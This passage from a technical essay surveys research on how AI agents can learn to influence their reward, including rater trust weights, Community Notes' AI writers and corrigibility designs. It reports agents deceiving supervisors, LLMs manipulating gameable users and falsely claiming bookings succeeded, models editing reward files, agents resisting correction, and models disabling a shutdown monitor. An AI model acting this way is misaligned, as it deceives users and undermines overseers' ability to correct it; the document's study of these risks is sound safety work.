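That protection depends on the system scoring a step before it updates the weights. ESA updates them first, so an audited first step in the two-rater example earns 0.25 for the plain case and 0.75 for the awkward one. Even a one-step learner therefore prefers the awkward case. The best totals are 6.25 for the plain case and 8.25 for the awkward one. Once the learner chooses the awkward case more than 70 per cent of the time, flattery earns more than honest work at each later step, even if the learner can't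 observe the weights. It can then learn the rest of the plan without looking ahead.

Rare audits weaken the effect. If the system audits the first step with probability 0.1, the expected first rewards are 0.475 and 0.525. The one-step learner still prefers the awkward case, but it keeps working honestly if it can't observe the weights, because the average reward for flattery is only 0.525.

A developer might choose ESA's order on purpose, because in both cases the new weights bring the reward closer to the answer's true value, which is 0 for the plain case and 1 for the awkward one. Scoring with the old weights and updating afterwards would remove the one-step learner's preference but make this step's reward less accurate. That change wouldn't help with whole-episode training, which would still compare 6.5 with 8.0.

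### Algorithms that ignore part of the environment

The choice of algorithm can also determine whether an agent resists supervision. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out, for instance because a supervisor steps in.

In one environment, the agent performs a task either in a simulation or in reality. It can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, while completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives it a reward of −3.

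| Algorithm | Where the agent goes | What it tries in simulation | What it tries in reality | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | Supervisor stops it, −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | Supervisor stops it, −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | Exploits where nobody intervenes, 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | Deceives the supervisor, 3 |

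For each algorithm, all 100 training runs reached the same policy. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will get to take its best next action, so they never account for the supervisor's intervention. Virtual Sarsa similarly uses the action the policy would have chosen. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place, so it learns to avoid situations where the supervisor steps in. Evolution strategies vary whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, which led to a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents may be the most desirable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious.

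Q-learning ignores a supervisor's overrides, which change the action, but it can take into account changes in rater weights, which change the reward. It does so if the state includes the weights, because a change in them is then an ordinary change of state.

Langlois and Everitt make a similar point with a grid world where drinking a bottle of whisky makes the agent's later actions erratic. An agent trained with Q-learning drinks the whisky because the algorithm doesn't account for the altered actions. If the experimenters recorded the action the agent chose instead of the altered one, the whisky's effect would count as part of the environment's response, and the agent would learn to avoid the bottle. The effects an algorithm ignores therefore depend partly on how the developers describe the problem to it.

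None of their four algorithms is a policy-gradient method. Evolution strategies are the closest to whole-episode training, since both score behaviour by the total reward that follows it.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

Even if developers make each learner short-sighted, selecting among learners can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a small test in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

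| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, which should make the agent maximize only the present reward and so defect. REINFORCE defected almost every time.

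They then added population-based training, which tunes many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the procedure copied them. The same happened in a prediction task where one deliberately bad guess made a later target easier to predict.

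Agents learned to cooperate even when they were compared after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, and so is already receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation. The same correlation led Q-learning to keep cooperating without any population. Even with $\gamma$ at 0, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

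Something similar can happen when a developer trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest observed reward. Suppose a group of one-step learners can observe the weights in the two-rater example, and the system scores the first step before the update. The learners have no preference between the plain case and the awkward one, so some settle on each. Those that settle on the awkward case flatter and finish with an observed reward of 8.0, while the others finish with 6.5. The developer therefore keeps an agent that moves the weights, though no learner received credit for moving them.

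Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that can change who its users are. This resembles changing rater weights, since a user who leaves no longer provides feedback. The system predicts which type of article a user will click and puts that type at the top. Users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them, and seeing a topic always increases their interest in it.

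Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. One type of user usually took over within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and caused less change below that level. The researchers built the shifting audience into the environment, so the experiment shows how selection can speed up such a shift but doesn't measure how often real recommenders cause one.

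Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy, so it gains no advantage when the learners are compared. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in the small tests, although it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and a comparison after every step. It didn't work well in the news recommender. For rater weights, each copy would need its own set, because a learner that changed a shared set would still benefit after the swap.

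### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

One-step learning has an obvious cost, because many useful actions earn nothing until later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this, intended for future AI systems whose strategies people may not understand well enough to evaluate. The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

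$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must predict the action's consequences without observing them. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it receives now, for example by misleading the overseer.

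In the MONA coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes test cases and then writes code that has to pass them, so it helps set the standard for its own work. The first reward depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. Ordinary training produced correct tests that were too simple, followed by poor code that passed them. The MONA agents earned less observed reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same step-by-step rewards and explored the cheating strategy, so the difference came from how training assigned credit.

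In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, but with MONA it didn't. In a grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice, longer optimisation horizons made the cheating more likely.

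In the two-rater example, MONA would remove the agent's reason to choose the awkward case for its effect on later weights. It wouldn't repair weights that had already shifted, so flattery could still earn 0.75 at a later step. It also wouldn't help with ESA's order of scoring, because the weight change then affects the reward for the same step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't address single-step reward hacking.

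The approval also has to be independent of what happens afterward. When the researchers in the loan experiment based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the encoding came back. An overseer in the two-rater example would recreate the problem by approving the first step after seeing the later observed rewards, which total 7.5 after the awkward case and 6 after the plain one.

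MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. They considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and don't recommend it for them.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with learned approval in the camera grid world. In the published results for that environment, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. Heath replaced MONA's perfect approval signal with two learned classifiers, one for intended behaviour and one for cheating. In his best run the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. This is weak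 evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails at the task may not be competent enough to cheat. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million.

### Whether the trained policy pursues reward

None of these results requires the trained agent to have reward as its goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people are too quick to assume trained agents will have that goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which need not include a desire for reward. A later note limits the essay to model-free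 policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, so it doesn't cover agents that plan with a model.

Training can favour moving the weights even though the objection is right about what the policy contains. The policy-gradient learner in the two-rater example consists of two adjustable numbers, the probability of choosing the awkward case and the probability of flattering. It has no representation of raters, weights or reward, but training leads it to the plan that moves the weights.

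*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a more general version of this reply. Some people expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward, others expect a collection of context-dependent habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The post points out that these predictions share a justification, because an AI with any of these motivations could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. By "motivation" it means only a description of behaviour that helps to predict it.

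In the two-rater example, an agent might choose the awkward case and flatter because it pursues observed reward, or because it has acquired a taste for unusual methods and a habit of praising people. Either agent earns 8.0, so the reward doesn't favor one over the other in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. That is a reason to take reward-seeking agents seriously, but it doesn't show that training usually produces them.

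The two agents would behave differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the developers reset both weights to ½ and stopped the audits. Flattery would then earn 0.5 and honest work 0.6, so a reward-seeking agent that knew this would return to honest work, while the habitual flatterer might keep flattering. If the agents instead gained access to the file that stores the weights, the reward-seeking agent would have a reason to edit it. The flatterer would have no habit that led it to do so, unless training had already rewarded it for editing similar files.

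## What has been observed in trained systems?

There appears to be no published experiment in which a trained agent changed learned rater weights and gained from it. This is only weak evidence about how likely the behaviour is, because researchers who study learned weights, like Ghasemi and Crowley, have mostly focused on dishonest raters. For example, *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) deals with networks in which evaluators score the answers of language models. An evaluator's trust weight rises when its scores deviate little and falls when they deviate a lot. The attackers control some evaluators but, by assumption, can't change the answers.

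A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could train one agent with ESA and another with frozen rater weights, in an environment where each agent can choose what kind of case the system audits. They could then check whether only the first agent steers towards cases that discredit its stricter raters. For now, the evidence comes from experiments on parts of the path from the agent's first action, through the ratings and rater weights, to its later reward.

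Trained models have learned to influence the feedback they receive, and researchers have shown that a model's outputs can change the reward function later used to train it. Neither effect occurred through rater weights.

### Training on feedback from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the first step in this process, where an agent's behaviour affects its ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations from 1 to 10. In each round, the model was trained to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth, and the updated model then produced the conversations for the next round.

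| Setting | What earns good ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Apparent success, when the booking tool has failed and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking went through |
| Advice | A harmful action that the user is unsure about and then enjoys | To play down the dangers |
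| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to behave harmfully, and this behaviour became more extreme.

The settings test different kinds of influence. Users in the therapy setting resemble rater B in the budget example, because they reliably reward validation, which the model only has to exploit. In the booking setting, the model deceives the rater about the facts. The advice setting comes closest to the full path, because an early message changes what the user does, and that experience then affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. But this influence changes the ratings themselves, and no trust estimate determines how much they count.

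Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, the model learned to target them and behaved properly with the rest. It could tell them apart because it saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible and the others as independent.

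In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the model also learned to target gameable users when the only sign of gameability in their profiles was a preference for red over blue. In the runs with the least obvious clues, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users. These rates don't apply to the 2 per cent case, because when the model is unsure whom it is talking to, the reward it can expect from harmful advice depends on how common gameable users are.

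Even if gameable users make up only 2 per cent of all users, each one's rating is the whole reward for their own conversations, because nobody else rates them. The other 98 per cent protect the gameable users only to the extent that the model can't tell the two groups apart.

Selecting extreme conversations could also act as a crude form of rater weighting. If developers pick the top and bottom sixteenths from all users together, a user who rates everything near the middle has no influence on training. The model's behaviour then helps determine whose feedback counts, although these experiments don't isolate that effect.

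The researchers tried two remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety data into every round, in some runs as much as 75 per cent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests.
- **Filtering.** Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before they could serve as good examples. The researchers tried several versions, and none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

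Tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the problem. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Random audits could miss the problem too, because a system that audited one conversation in ten would audit one with a gameable user only about once in every 500 conversations.

These experiments give only limited evidence about agents that plan past a change in their reward. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two turns. They also gave some models a private scratchpad. A few of the notes looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of the reasoning justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

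All the users were simulated, and some of the situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always fails. The researchers point out that paid raters should be harder to target, since a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. This is less reassuring for learned weights, because in the two-rater example both raters score everything, and the agent only needs to recognise a case that makes the strict rater look bad.

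### Shaping the data behind the reward

*Alignment Tampering* reports experiments on a later step, in which feedback on a model's outputs changes its reward function. In RLHF, raters usually compare responses that the model itself wrote. If its better responses happen to share an irrelevant feature, raters who care only about quality will keep choosing responses with that feature. Their labels record only which response won, so the reward model can learn to reward the feature as well as quality.

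The researchers deliberately built a model with this flaw. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained a certain common phrase, the model gave either a good answer that included the word "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a training pair. Only the best response contained "AI" in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the worst did in 0.12 per cent. A survey with human raters gave similar figures of 36 and 1.3 per cent.

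A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings reversed one of GPT-4.1's preferences. When GPT-4.1 compared two answers that differed mainly in whether they contained the word "AI", it preferred the one without it 79 per cent of the time. In a similar comparison, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer with the word 77 per cent of the time.

Training then raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19 to 100 per cent, both with PPO and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Generating 16 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the share from 20 to 60 per cent. This method also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and concern for self-preservation.

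Some of the amplification of "AI" did not depend on a changed reward function. Four independent reward models preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar, but they still amplified the word because the flawed model used it in its better answers. To separate the two effects, the researchers used a reward model trained on the biased pairs to train two models without the flaw. The share of responses containing "AI" rose from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. The changed reward function therefore passed the bias on, but the effect was much weaker than in the model built to have the flaw.

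Methods for making reward models more robust didn't solve the problem. The table shows the results with PPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, so 0.5 means no improvement.

| Method | Approach | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Win rate reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoRM | Tries to discard irrelevant features of the preference data | 0.59 | 0.64 |
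| RRM | Adds training examples that help to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | Averages the internal parameters of several reward models | 1.0 | Above 0.9 |

The two methods that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model largely suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but also slowed the improvement in quality. The bias fell because the model that generated the new responses used "AI" in nearly all of them. Both responses in a new pair therefore usually contained the word, so the comparison gave no reason to favour it.

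A system that learned rater weights from this reward model could make matters worse. Suppose developers scored raters by how often they agreed with it, as Lockhart and colleagues did with their classifier. On pairs that differ mainly in the word "AI", a rater who always preferred the answer without it would agree with the reward model only 23 per cent of the time, so their feedback would count for less. If the two sets of comparisons are similar enough to combine, GPT-4.1 could agree with the reward model on at most 44 per cent of the pairs, even though its own rankings trained that model. These agreement rates are calculated from the published figures, and nobody seems to have tested the effect on rater weights.

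*Alignment Tampering* leaves open whether this kind of flaw arises in ordinary training. A small bias may be enough, since it was amplified when only 5 per cent of the training pairs favoured the word. But the researchers chose the feature, and the flawed model didn't need to know anything about its training. The experiments show that a model's outputs can change its reward function, but not that a model learns to do this because it benefits.

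The most direct way to change a reward function is to edit the code that computes it. In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed that language models can alter files that define a reward function. Williams and colleagues note that the models did this after a carefully designed series of training tasks, and only in very rare cases. According to *Alignment Tampering*, actual training didn't use the altered files, so the edits couldn't affect the reward that trained the models.

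### AI authors and human raters on Community Notes

Community Notes, a large public system on X (formerly Twitter), has both AI authors and learned estimates of its raters. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. An algorithm uses the ratings to classify each note as Helpful, Not Helpful or needing more ratings, and everyone on X can see the Helpful ones. AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*.

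The algorithm estimates two things about each rater. One is the rater's viewpoint, which it learns by predicting every rating as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is rater $u$'s tendency to do so, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score. If a shared viewpoint explains why people like a note, their approval adds little to $i_n$, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree to score highly.

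The other estimate is closer to a rater weight. An older version of the system's public documentation, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives each rater a score of

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t},$$

where $t$ is the number of valid ratings, $s$ is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and $h$ is the number of times the rater approved a note that other raters strongly agreed was abusive. A rating is valid only if the note ends up Helpful or Not Helpful and the rater judged it before that result was known. Raters who score below 0.66 are left out of a second round of scoring, so their weight in that round is zero. These rules may have changed since.

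Under these rules, rating an AI note can raise or lower a rater's score, because AI notes go through the same scoring algorithm as human notes. A rater with seven matches in ten valid ratings has a score of 0.70. If this person rejects an AI note that later becomes Helpful, the score falls to 7/11, or 0.64, and their ratings no longer count in the second round.

AI notes are common enough for this to matter. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, an AI system they built and run at SpaceXAI. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes that became Helpful. Its notes received 22 per cent of all ratings. Their share of *valid* ratings could be higher or lower, because it depends on which notes reached a final status and when people rated them.

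#### Deleting a note before the verdict

The Community Writer also deletes some of its own notes. It checks the ratings every 60 seconds, and once a note has at least three, a statistical model predicts how likely the note is to become Helpful. If that likelihood is low enough, the system deletes the note, often before it has the five ratings effectively needed to become Not Helpful.

Deletion is meant to save raters' time, but it also helps the writer. An AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is Helpful notes minus Not Helpful notes, divided by all the notes that count. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 20 become Helpful and 10 Not Helpful. Its hit rate is 10 per cent, which allows 50 notes a day. If it deletes those 10 in time, they still count in the total but are no longer subtracted, so the hit rate rises to 20 per cent, which allows the maximum of 500 notes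 a day, leaving aside special cases in the quota rules.

Early deletion may also change who counts as a good rater. If a deleted note never gets a final status, raters who spotted that it was bad get no credit, and those who approved it aren't penalized. This inference combines the deletion system with the older scoring rules and appears in neither document.

In a constructed example, two people rate the same ten AI notes early, and only these ratings count towards their scores. Seven of the notes should become Helpful and three Not Helpful. One rater approves all ten, while the other rejects the three bad notes and three of the good ones.

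| Rater | Score if all ten notes get a final status | Score if the writer deletes the three bad notes early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| More critical | 7/10 = 0.70 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The two raters have the same standing if every note gets a final status. Early deletion removes the cases in which the critical rater was useful, so that rater's score falls below 0.66 and the rater loses influence, while the one who approves everything gets a perfect score.

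The effect is probably weaker in practice, because raters also judge notes by other writers. Among human notes with enough ratings or a final status, about 9 per cent become Not Helpful, so critical raters have other chances to show their judgement. The Community Writer would also have to delete enough notes with valid ratings to affect many people's scores.

#### Possible influence and observed influence

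Published evaluations of AI note writers mainly measure what happens to the notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that 13 per cent of one AI writer's notes became Helpful, a higher rate than for 85 per cent of human writers. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for human notes. Neither result shows whether AI notes changed the raters' standing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated data and found that it suppressed a substantial fraction of the genuinely helpful notes. This suggests that the mix of raters matters, but the study examined the behaviour of raters, not AI authors.

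There is no evidence that the Community Writer deletes notes in order to change whose ratings count. Its deletion model predicts a note's status from the ratings so far, which are split into three groups by the raters' estimated viewpoints. The prediction doesn't include any later benefit from changing a rater's score.

Training could still create a feedback loop. One of the Community Writer's models learned from data on what people had found helpful. If AI notes change whose ratings decide that a note is Helpful, they could change the data used to train the next version. Li and colleagues propose a more direct link, using a note's predicted helpfulness score as the reward. They warn that a system trained this way might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Their proposal would use simulated ratings from different types of user, so whether rater standing affected the reward would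 depend on how developers built the simulation.

The quota could favour some writers even if none plans ahead, much as selection favoured some learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The advantage would be weaker here because all writers face the same raters. A writer that drove critical raters out of the second round would also help any rival whose notes those raters disliked.

Researchers could measure part of the effect without training anything, because the scoring code and rating data are public. They could recalculate every rater's score without the AI notes and see who crosses the cut-off. The effect of deletion would be harder to measure, since they would have to estimate what status each deleted note would have received.

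## Can an agent plan without an interest in its future rater weights?

A short horizon stops an agent from steering its rater weights by making it disregard all later reward. Other designs let the agent plan ahead and let the weights keep changing with the evidence, but they score future outcomes so that the agent gains nothing from influencing the weights.

### Scoring the future with today's weights

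Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent imagines where each possible plan would lead and scores all of those outcomes with the reward function it has at the time of planning. If the reward function changes later, the agent plans again with the new one. An ordinary agent that plans at step $k$ adds up its future ratings $y_{m,t}$ with the weights of each future step. A current-reward-function agent uses the weights of step $k$ throughout:

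$$\sum_{t \ge k}\sum_m w_{m,t}\,y_{m,t} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t \ge k}\sum_m w_{m,k}\,y_{m,t}.$$

In the two-rater example, flattery at the fifth step then counts as 0.5 in the agent's first plan, even if the lenient rater will have three quarters of the weight by that step. The rule also works when the system updates the weights before it scores the audited step, because both cases earn 0.5 with the old weights.

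Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 described a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that judges such rewrites by its present goals will not choose to change those goals. In an extreme example from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an agent reads its reward function from an input terminal and can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$. An ordinary planner types in the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even with a one in a hundred chance of winning. If the agent instead scores the future with its original reward function, typing in a new one gains it nothing and leaves it with 10 fewer paperclips.

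*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that an agent with no interest in its future reward parameters is easiest to build when it knows its current ones. Rater weights are convenient because they are a few numbers that the system can copy. But the raters are also part of the implemented reward function, and nobody can ask them today about an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so developers would also need a frozen model of each rater. If they freeze only the weights, the agent can still gain by wearing the strict rater down until that rater rates flattery higher.

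### What the agent expects of its later self

The scoring rule doesn't specify what the agent assumes it will do later. Once the weights change, the agent will plan with the new ones and may abandon its earlier plan. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account (the foreseeing agent below) from agents that don't (the ignoring agent).

For the foreseeing agent, the diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate decision-maker. The first one chooses $A_1$ and wants a high total under today's weights, $W_1$. No arrow runs from the later weights $W_2$ to that total. But the second decision-maker chooses $A_2$ to do well under $W_2$, and its choice affects the later ratings $Y_2$. A path therefore remains:

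$$A_1 \to W_2 \to A_2 \to Y_2 \to R_2^{(1)},$$

where $R_2^{(1)}$ is the second step's reward as the first decision-maker scores it. The later weights no longer score the future, but they still determine what the agent's later self will do.

The ignoring agent's diagram has one decision-maker, which makes every choice in the plan to suit $W_1$. The arrow from $A_1$ to $W_2$ is still there, but no arrow leaves $W_2$. No directed path runs from the first action through the later weights to a reward, so the agent has no incentive to change those weights.

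An agent can know that its rater weights will change and still choose its actions as if the new weights would not affect its later decisions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this combination is logically possible. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* responds to the concern that a clever enough agent might recognize the premise as false and rebel against it. It argues that only the agent in the imagined world has the reward function, and the real system carries out what that agent would do. This is a good answer for a planner built to that specification, but a trained network that only approximates one could behave differently.

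### Both forms in the two-rater example

The table shows what each agent expects from each of the two first steps when ten more steps follow. In the last two columns, the system starts with a bad trust estimate that already favours the lenient rater.

| How the agent plans | Plain case, starting at ½ strict, ½ lenient | Awkward case, same start | Plain case, starting at ¼ strict, ¾ lenient | Awkward case, same start |
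| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| Ignoring | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Foreseeing | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 8.25 |

Starting from equal weights, the foreseeing agent predicts that its later self would flatter after the awkward case and work honestly after the plain case. The current weights give flattery only 0.5 a step, so the awkward case totals 5.5, compared with 6.5 for the plain case. The agent therefore protects the current balance, and would give up as much as 1.0 in immediate reward to do so. It still accepts the plain case's shift of the weights to ¾ and ¼, because honest work remains the best option at those weights.

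The same reasoning goes wrong when the agent starts from the bad estimate. The first step earns 0.75 in either case. An audit of the plain case would return the weights to ½ each, and the later self would work honestly for 0.6 a step. The awkward case would raise the lenient rater's weight to 0.9, and the later self would keep flattering, which is worth 0.75 a step under today's weights. The agent counts the correction as a loss of 1.5, so it chooses the awkward case, which has a true value of 1 instead of 6.

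If $w$ is the lenient rater's weight today and $w'$ the weight after the update, the foreseeing agent scores each later step at

$$\begin{cases} w & \text{if } w' > 0.6,\\ 0.6 & \text{if } w' < 0.6. \end{cases}$$

The agent has an incentive to keep the weight on whichever side of 0.6 it started. When $w$ is above 0.6, the agent loses $w - 0.6$ per step if a correction moves the weight below 0.6, so it resists correction more strongly the worse the estimate is. Over ten steps, it would give up 0.1 to keep a weight of 0.61 and 3.0 to keep a weight of 0.9.

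Everitt and colleagues show the same difference in the grid world of rocks and diamonds. The foreseeing agent avoids the user who would correct its mistaken reward function, and gathers rocks. The ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles, so it ends up gathering diamonds. According to the 2016 paper, a foreseeing agent whose goals change as it learns, as they do when it updates a trust estimate, will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

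Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem, which they call reward lock-in, when a system scores the whole future by a person's initial preferences. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may keep encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

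The ignoring agent neither resists correction nor guards against accidental changes to its rater weights. If it settles the tie with a coin toss, it takes the awkward case in half of runs, plans again with the new weights, and flatters. It averages a true value of 3.5 from either start, whereas the foreseeing agent gets 6 from the good start and 1 from the bad one. This gives developers a reason to prefer the foreseeing agent if they trust their starting estimate, and the ignoring agent if they expect to correct it.

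The training method may determine whether developers get the foreseeing or the ignoring agent. If they store every rating and calculate the first action's credit using the weights that applied when the agent took it, a policy that can observe the weights learns the foreseeing agent's preferences, because its later behaviour in real episodes has already adapted to the new weights. To get the ignoring agent, developers would have to simulate later steps in which the agent keeps following the old weights. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a hypothetical objective may constrain training. They also suggest that some versions of SARSA may naturally behave like the foreseeing agent, and Q-learning like the ignoring one. But this difference concerns only how the algorithms treat later actions, and both can still learn to value a change in the weights.

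### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused the update

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to remove the resistance without giving up foresight. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update that comes through an approved channel, so it has no reason to spend anything on preventing one. Its reward for an action is then what that action would be worth if it refused updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts them:

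$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

Here $a_0$ is the action with updates refused, $a_1$ is the same action with updates accepted, and $Q$ is the long-term value under the original goal. The agent maximises this reward one step at a time, so it accounts for later consequences only through $Q$.

In the two-rater example with the bad estimate, both cases are worth 8.25 if the agent refuses the update and $\delta$ more if it accepts. The agent no longer loses 1.5 by taking the plain case. But the two cases now tie, and Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent an update without reducing the agent's reward. Choosing the awkward case is such an action, since it replaces an audit that would correct the weights with one that makes them worse. To break the tie, developers would have to make the plain case slightly more rewarding.

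Hudson tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When they could disable the monitor and had the goal of passing the tests, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, they did so 1 per cent of the time. They still tried to exploit the tests about 92 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the transformation's purpose of making an agent accept correction without changing what it otherwise pursues. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it does not show whether training could instil such a goal.

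### Do rater weights satisfy the assumptions?

Everitt and colleagues prove their results under three assumptions, each corresponding to arrows missing from the diagram. The first and third must hold for the ignoring agent to have no interest in the weights. All three must hold for the foreseeing agent to be interested only in preserving them.

#### Privacy

Planning without an interest in future rater weights requires that the reward function not directly affect the rest of the world. Rater weights break this assumption if raters learn their weights and react to them. Suppose the system pays raters by weight, and the rater with less weight starts copying the other. After the awkward case, the strict rater also gives flattery a 1. Flattery then scores 1 under any weights, including today's, so both kinds of agent expect 10.5 from the awkward case. They expect only 6.5 from the plain case,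 after which the lenient rater copies the strict one. The incentive to change the weights has returned, and the difference of 4.0 is larger than the ordinary agent's original gain of 1.5.

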